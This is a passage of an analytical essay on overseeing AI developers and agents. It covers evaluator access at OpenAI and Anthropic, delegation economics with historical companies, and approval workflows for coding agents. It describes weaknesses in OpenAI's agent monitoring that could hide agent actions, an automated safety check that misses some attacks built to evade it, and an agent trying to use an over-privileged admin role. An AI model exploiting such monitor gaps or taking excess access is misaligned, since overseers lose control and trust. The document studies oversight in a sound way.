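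OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved.

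Limiting access is reasonable, since Slack messages can contain personal matters and secrets about unrelated products, but the rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. In May, some people at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board weeks before its executives had to deal with the consequences. A company can't list the employees who know about a problem before it knows about the problem itself. The rule also lets OpenAI find out which employees are reporting bad news. American aviation, by contrast, sent pilots' reports to NASA, which cannot punish the pilots.

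Apollo also can't publish what it learned from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The disclosure tells readers that a question exists and lets them draw a sceptical conclusion, which they couldn't do if the company never mentioned the subject. An attestation would put OpenAI on record, so a false one could be held against it later.

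### The dismissed researchers

Before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of improper information sharing in connection with an outside safety collaboration. All three have since called the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote about watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and about asking colleagues why the company was having such conversations at all after Altman's promise.

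The three have a grievance, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who share secrets without permission. Whether OpenAI treated them fairly depends on what they shared, with whom, and what they understood the rules to be. Anyone can check their criticism of the agreements without settling that question, because the terms are published, and they fall short of the promised employee-level access.

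The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right, either. Suppose an engineer values telling an assessor about a problem at 5 units and would lose 100 by being fired. The engineer will keep quiet if the chance of dismissal seems higher than 5%. Three dismissals in a small field could easily push the engineer's estimate above that, particularly if people are unsure which conversations the rules permit. OpenAI could lower the estimate by publishing a rule that protects anything an employee tells an assessor in good faith, even if the assessor then has to keep it confidential.

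### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because models that help build better models could quickly gain dangerous abilities. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed staff and examined Anthropic's forecasts and data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

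METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

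In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, reporting that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because individual output is not the same as the company's progress. The two figures can be compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole job takes 45% + 4.6% ≈ 50% of the original time, so the company goes only about twice as fast.

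METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

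This was withholding rather than lying, since 1.97 is less than two. Only someone with access to both versions could have caught the omission. It mattered because Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for how fast its research may accelerate before it has to take further precautions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

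### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. For example, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and said it was not confident in its final view.

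Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

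His argument about risk is serious. If the report had explained which techniques save the most time, some competitors would have copied them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. A government official with no stake in the market could read the full version and report whether each redacted passage would have helped a competitor. That would check the redactions without making the passages public.

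Redactions can mislead readers even when a company doesn't select them to flatter itself. Suppose six of an evaluator's ten important findings point to a large speed-up and four don't. The company removes whatever would help its rivals. Findings that explain a speed-up would help them most, so it removes five of the six and only one of the other four. Readers then see one finding that points to a large speed-up and three that don't, although most of the original ten did. METR partly guards against this by stating that it relied on redacted evidence, so readers know not to judge its conclusion by the visible evidence alone.

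Readers can follow the test scores of models that Anthropic has released, and compare METR's figure with the 1.7-fold acceleration that Anthropic gave for the same index when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Readers can see how those models scored but can't test them, and thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. So the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes mainly from models that outsiders can't examine.

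They can also weigh the limitations METR listed. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

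Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had explained in September why a verdict without its evidence is worth less in AI than in other fields. A financial auditor can compare accounts with settled rules, so readers know roughly what a clean opinion means. AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, therefore thinks other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods. The argument is persuasive for general results, such as how well a monitoring system works, but weaker for the technical recipes McCandlish wanted to protect, since researchers could develop safety standards without most of them.

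### Rights on paper and in use

A company's formal powers don't reliably indicate how much it will remove. For an October review of another part of the same risk report, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they probably had fewer secrets to disclose. They may also have written more cautiously because they knew Anthropic could veto publication.

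The November assessment fell under older terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October terms, which cover METR's embedded work, let it redact only information in defined categories. UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as examples. If those are the only categories, an analysis of research bottlenecks would not clearly fall under any of them. METR's first embedded report will therefore be a better test of Anthropic's commitment than the November assessment, provided that Anthropic doesn't interpret "architecture" to include anything that improves its models.

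METR's right to disclose redactions is an improvement on the July exercise at OpenAI, when it had no such right. In that exercise, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of view. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. An evaluation like this can make a company safer and still leave the public relying on the company's word that it is. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

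### Have the evaluators been lenient?

METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the small sample and framing of an internal survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR even greater access. This suggests that avoiding exclusion was probably not METR's overriding concern, and that Anthropic was not set on punishing criticism.

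The November conclusion is weaker evidence of independence, because it isn't clear which answer Anthropic wanted. A rapid acceleration is embarrassing for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like that it is improving its models twice as fast. METR had not expected a marked acceleration, so at least it was not just confirming what it already believed.

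A shared outlook is harder to rule out. People move between AI companies and the organizations that assess them; METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Staff on both sides have similar training and worry about similar dangers. This could make evaluators too trusting of colleagues they know to be sincere, or too alarmed, since people who devote their careers to the risks of AI are unlikely to think those risks small. The published assessments provide no good evidence of bias in either direction, but they would be unlikely to reveal it, because no second team has repeated the work with the same access.

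The study of state and federal bank examiners worked because both examined the same banks. METR and Apollo could do something similar on a small scale if OpenAI let each of them assess the same training run without seeing the other's findings. If their conclusions differed, someone could go back to the evidence to find out why.

Readers also need to know what an evaluation did not cover. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and surveys. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but it explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed that the review covered this question.

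### Taking the choice away from the company

One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a body they don't control to choose and pay the evaluators. Six evaluators at each of six companies, at $500,000 per evaluator, would cost $18 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing power.

A pool would do the most good where a commercial firm such as Faculty or Goodfire would otherwise depend on its client. It would do less for METR, which already takes no fee. The pool's main advantage would be the power to assign evaluators, but the small number of qualified organizations limits that power. A lottery would sometimes send a team to a company whose systems it doesn't understand, or to one where its staff recently worked. Assigning two organizations to each company in rotation would be more practical than a pure lottery.

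Since 2002, American law has regulated auditors more strictly, although each listed company still chooses and pays its own audit firm. A committee of the company's board, not its managers, must hire the auditor. The law also bars the auditor from selling the same client many kinds of consulting, and a levy on listed companies funds the body that inspects auditors. AI companies could adopt similar rules now. A ban on evaluators selling other services to a company they assess would raise questions about Goodfire's work at OpenAI and Faculty's at Anthropic, but would not affect METR's.

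A fund also can't compel a company to open its files. OpenAI links its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. The European code of practice asks its signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but lets the companies choose the evaluators.

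Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which evaluators cannot do. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can decline to show Apollo a document on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. In a lawsuit, it would have to persuade a judge that those grounds justified withholding it. But a lawsuit deals with harm that has already happened, and the threat of one gives OpenAI's lawyers another reason to be careful about what evaluators may write down.

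## How much to leave to the subordinate's discretion

Audits, second inspectors and embedded evaluators all give the principal more information, but a principal who knows more will also interfere more. Subordinates who expect the principal to overrule them have less reason to work out what the right decision is, and the principal may lose more from this than it gains from its own research.

### The right to decide

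Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a board may have the right to reject any plan that a division sends it. If the directors know little about the division, they will approve nearly every plan, because any alternative they picked themselves would probably be worse. The head of the division then has real authority, although the board keeps formal authority.

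In the model, head office and a manager both investigate possible projects. If head office learns enough to choose, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager does, head office approves his favourite, which is usually worth somewhat less to it. If neither does, no project goes ahead. When head office is informed more often, the manager gets his favourite less often, so he gains less from investigating.

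Suppose head office's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the manager's is worth 80 on average. Suppose also that the manager adjusts his effort so that his chance of finding a project equals the chance that head office will be uninformed. If head office is informed half the time, it can expect

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 70,

before paying for its own research. If it never looked into projects at all, the manager would always find one, and head office would get 80.

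| Chance that head office is informed | Chance that the manager finds a project | Value to head office | Value if the manager always found a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 | 85 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 90 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 | 95 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 | 98 |

Head office has to be informed more than three quarters of the time before its own knowledge makes up for the manager's lost initiative. This result depends on the two sides mostly agreeing. If the manager's favourite option were worth only 40 to head office, more knowledge would help head office no matter how often it was already informed.

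Even a head office that knows its scrutiny discourages the manager will find it hard to hold back. Once the manager has done his work, being informed about half the decisions would raise the head office's expected value from 80 to 90, so it is tempted to look. The manager foresees this and works less. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the head office can limit its own ability to intervene by taking on more subordinates than it can follow closely. A boss's promise to play golf instead would not be believable, because she could always go back to her desk. The head office could also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, or give the manager a contractual right to decide.

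Auditing for theft is still useful. The Indonesian officials who took money from road projects knew in advance what counted as wrong, and closer checking improves behaviour in such cases. With a new project, nobody knows the right choice until somebody has done the research. A head office can therefore check a manager's accounts closely and still leave the choice of projects to him.

A superior's right to overrule can also make subordinates withhold information. Suppose a manager gets 10 from his preferred project, which he has a 70% chance of finding, and an average of 4 from head office's. He also has information that would make head office 10 percentage points more likely to reach its own view. If head office has the right to decide, sharing the information lowers his expected payoff from 7 to 4 in one case out of ten, so he withholds it. If he has the right to decide, head office's view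 matters only in the 30% of cases where he has found nothing, and then it helps him, so he shares it. Aghion and Tirole show that a manager with the right to decide can instead share less when the two sides largely agree and reporting takes some effort, because he may not bother.

Head office can take a middle course by letting the manager go ahead and stopping him later if necessary. If stopping a project costs 30, head office will tolerate a project that loses it 20 but stop one that loses it 80. The manager keeps most of his initiative, and head office avoids the worst mistakes, provided it can still undo them.

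### Two companies run by letter

Distance largely determined how much discretion the overseas trading companies left to their agents. In the seventeenth century, a letter from London to India and the reply took well over a year, so the directors of the English East India Company could rarely overrule their agents there in time.

From the 1660s and 1670s the Company let its employees trade for themselves within Asia, while it kept the trade with Europe. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made the employment contracts work, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose. (A bond was a sum that a new employee pledged to forfeit for misconduct.)

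Salaries were too small to keep anyone honest. A junior clerk earned £5 a year. Suppose he could steal £200 from the Company, with a 30% chance of being caught and dismissed. If he expected to stay for 20 years, dismissal would cost him £100 in salary, so the expected penalty would be only £30. If he also made £95 a year from private trade, dismissal would cost him £2,000, and the expected penalty would be £600, more than he could steal. Bonds may have been a weak deterrent because the Company had to prove misconduct in England when the witnesses were in India, whereas it could dismiss a man on suspicion.

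*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) makes a larger claim for private trade, this time by ships' captains. It reconstructs 4,572 of the Company's voyages between 1601 and 1833. Many captains went from port to port in Asia instead of sailing home as ordered, using space in the Company's ships to trade for themselves. Their detours linked ports that had not been part of the Company's network. In Scientific American's *Rogue Captains Built First Global Market*, Erikson says the Company ended up with a larger network and more kinds of goods, and could respond better to changes in Asian markets.

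This looks like initiative in Aghion and Tirole's sense, since directors in London could hardly have known which ports were worth visiting. But Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were already trading for themselves by 1620, and that the Company sometimes noticed and punished such misconduct. There is also stronger evidence that the detours widened the network than that they made the Company richer. A ship that spent an extra season in Asia was not carrying goods to London, and nobody can observe how the Company would have done with obedient captains.

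Private trade could also suit the Company and still harm India. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (reproduced in Econlib, 2014) that the Company's employees wanted to make a fortune and leave, and had no lasting interest in the country they governed. Better reports to London would not have changed those motives, and Smith thought that "the most perfect information would not necessarily put an end to their oppressions."

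The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, kept tighter control. It ran trading posts in what is now northern Canada, where Cree and other Indigenous traders exchanged furs for goods such as guns and kettles. Its ships usually came once a year. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, historians were almost unanimous that a chartered company's employees were its worst enemies, but few had gone to the archives to check.

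*Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1990) argues that the Hudson's Bay Company understood its agency problem and addressed it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. The company paid senior men well and rewarded good service. It trained some staff from boyhood as apprentices, which gave it years to judge them before trusting them with a post. It also restricted private trading and searched ships and baggage for hidden furs.

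The Company sent its traders a price list, but they usually charged more and recorded the surplus in their accounts. Suppose the list priced a kettle at eight beaver skins, and a trader sold 100 kettles for ten each. If he reported 900 skins and kept the other 100, the London office could confirm that 100 kettles had gone and 900 skins had arrived. It would learn about the other 100 only if somebody found them on the way home.

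| Company | What London could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | The amount and quality of goods that reached London, and what they sold for | Market conditions in Asia when an employee bought them, and most of his private deals |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Furs received against goods sent out, and the contents of returning ships | The price a trader had really obtained, and how hard he had tried to attract trade |

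This may explain why the two companies treated private trade differently. Furs bound for London had to go through a few posts and ships, so a search had a fair chance of finding them. The East India Company could not watch every port in Asia, so it did better to give permission for private trade and threaten to withdraw it.

Carlos and Nicholas's reading has several weaknesses. A company's rules may not control its employees, and its records show only the private trade that somebody noticed. Jones and Ville (1996), in *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, objected that chartered companies owed their success more to monopoly than to efficient management. A monopolist can survive a lot of theft, so the Hudson's Bay Company's survival is weak evidence that its controls worked. Loyalty may also explain some of the good conduct that economists attribute to pay and searches. Stephen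 (2006), in *Masters and Servants*, discusses models of the Company as a household, in which employees owed their master obedience and he owed them care. Private trade was also not always forbidden. According to *Covenant Servants*, men at the bay could trap or trade privately and split the proceeds with the Company or with the captain of the supply ship.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports a randomized field experiment with about 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought ordinary supplies such as paper and pens for government offices. An outside accounts office normally had to approve each purchase before they could pay, and it could delay approval by asking for more documents.

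The researchers gave some randomly chosen officers more autonomy. These officers could spend some cash without prior approval, and the accounts office had to work from a fixed list of documents. Others could earn a bonus for getting good value, some had both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the rest carried on as before. All the officers recorded purchases in the same online system, so the researchers could compare prices for goods of similar quality.

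Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9% without lowering quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Both results depended on the supervising accounts office. Autonomy helped most where the office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and bonuses worked only where such delays were uncommon. Suppliers are likely to charge more to a customer who pays late, so an officer whose payments are delayed can do little to lower the price.

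The experiment supports Aghion and Tirole only in part. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on purchasing, as the model predicts. But the extra time lowered prices only where supervisors had caused delays, so some of the gain probably came from bypassing an obstructive supervisor rather than from new initiative. Officers with honest and prompt supervisors gained little from autonomy. A government that knows which supervisors are slow could therefore give autonomy to the officers under them and bonuses to the other officers.

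Rasul and Rogger's study of the Nigerian civil service, *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), points the same way, though it is not an experiment. They compared independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects, such as roads and wells, with surveys of how the responsible organizations managed their staff. Organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy completed about 18% more of their projects, while those that scored one standard deviation higher on monitoring and incentives completed about 14% fewer.

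These figures are correlations, so the practices that go with finished projects may not cause them. A ministry may monitor its staff closely because its projects keep failing, or give autonomy to staff who have already proved competent. Rasul and Rogger allowed for differences between kinds of project but could not rule out such explanations. Close monitoring may also measure paperwork more than results. The Punjab experiment makes Rasul and Rogger's interpretation more plausible, because it assigned autonomy at random and found a benefit.

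### Approving an AI agent's actions

Until recently, most operators of AI agents kept formal authority in the strictest way, by approving each action before the agent took it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to show the user a command, such as one that deletes a file, and wait for permission by default.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to use the agent in an artificial environment, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in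 a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both the check and a human approval would have stopped 943 instead of 937. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default.

Anthropic was defending a change that lets its product work longer without interruption, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. They would probably have been more careful with their own files, but they probably would not have caught anything close to 89%. The check also does worse against commands designed to get past it. Apollo Research, which also assesses OpenAI's models, found that it missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

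Studies in hospitals point to the same problem with frequent approvals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computerized prescription warnings. Clinicians stopped reading the warnings partly because many were irrelevant.

Users pay more attention when they know enough to disagree. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Users know what the program is supposed to do, so they can tell from a plan whether the agent has understood. A single command is harder to judge. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control. Only a user who knew what that role allowed could have spotted the problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms,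 the user has formal authority over both plans and commands but real authority mainly over plans.

Experienced users give an agent more discretion but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise but have switched to stepping in when something goes wrong, much like the head office that lets a project start and stops it if necessary.

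That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder jobs that need more correction. People who distrusted it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many were needed. The first half of the finding fits independent work cited by Anthropic, Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by AI agents.

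People supervise difficult work less closely than simple work. Among agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, a human was involved in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes mistakenly classified a human as involved.

Stepping in later works only if the operator can still undo the damage. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on an AI agent's authority over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and the model labeled only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. If the model's labels are correct, asking for human approval only for those actions would eliminate more than 99% of the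 requests that approving every action would require. Fewer requests would not be enough, because even early in a session the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. A reviewer also needs to see what the command would destroy.

Anthropic argues that it is too early for laws to prescribe how people should supervise agents, and that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from this view, but the evidence supports it for routine commands. The evidence against a rule that covers only irreversible actions is much weaker, because no study here tested one.

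Developers also limit what an operator can decide. An AI system that draws up a manager's options can gain real authority, as the Ming secretaries did by drafting replies, but its developer has already restricted which options it will recommend (Park 2026, *Behavioural feasible set*). Park tested models on 20 business decisions with two options each and found that a model trained to follow its developer's values was much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a good reason to. The developer will have intended some of this rigidity. A model that refuses to hide a safety defect, for example, should keep refusing even when the company is short of money.

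### A subordinate with no effort to withhold

The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model searches less when he expects head office to overrule him. An AI agent has no such reason to search less, because it doesn't get tired and loses nothing by preparing a plan that the user rejects. It belongs in the last column of the earlier table, where head office gains whenever it knows more. Being fully informed is worth 20 there, so a review is worthwhile if it costs 5 but not if it costs 30. An operator therefore doesn't need to overload itself deliberately or promise not to interfere. The operator also can't copy the East India Company by giving the agent a privilege worth keeping, for the same reason that pay and dismissal have little effect on AI agents.

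Close control of AI agents still slows them down and limits what they can find out. If an agent needs 40 approvals and the user takes three minutes over each, it waits for two hours. An agent without access to the customer database won't discover that the records in it are wrong. The operator then loses information much as head office does when a manager stops looking, although the cause is a permission setting rather than a lack of effort.

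Rejections could also affect later models. If users reject plans more often when they list the risks, a developer that trains its next model on those decisions will teach it to omit the risks, just as a weak judge would. Users would then hear less about what might go wrong, as they would from a manager who feared being overruled.

AI agents can also agree too readily, as Aradhyamath warned. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the authority gradient in aviation, where a large gap in rank can keep a junior pilot from questioning the captain. They want AI agents to stop and challenge a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to cause harm. Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right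 moments. Its questions will also do little good if the user answers them without reading them.

The people who review an agent's work can choose to put in less effort. If an automated check already blocks most dangerous commands, a reviewer has less reason to read each one, just as an agency has less reason to investigate when it expects another agency to do so. The reviewer has even less reason to read each command if the operator also overrules her whenever a rejection delays the work.
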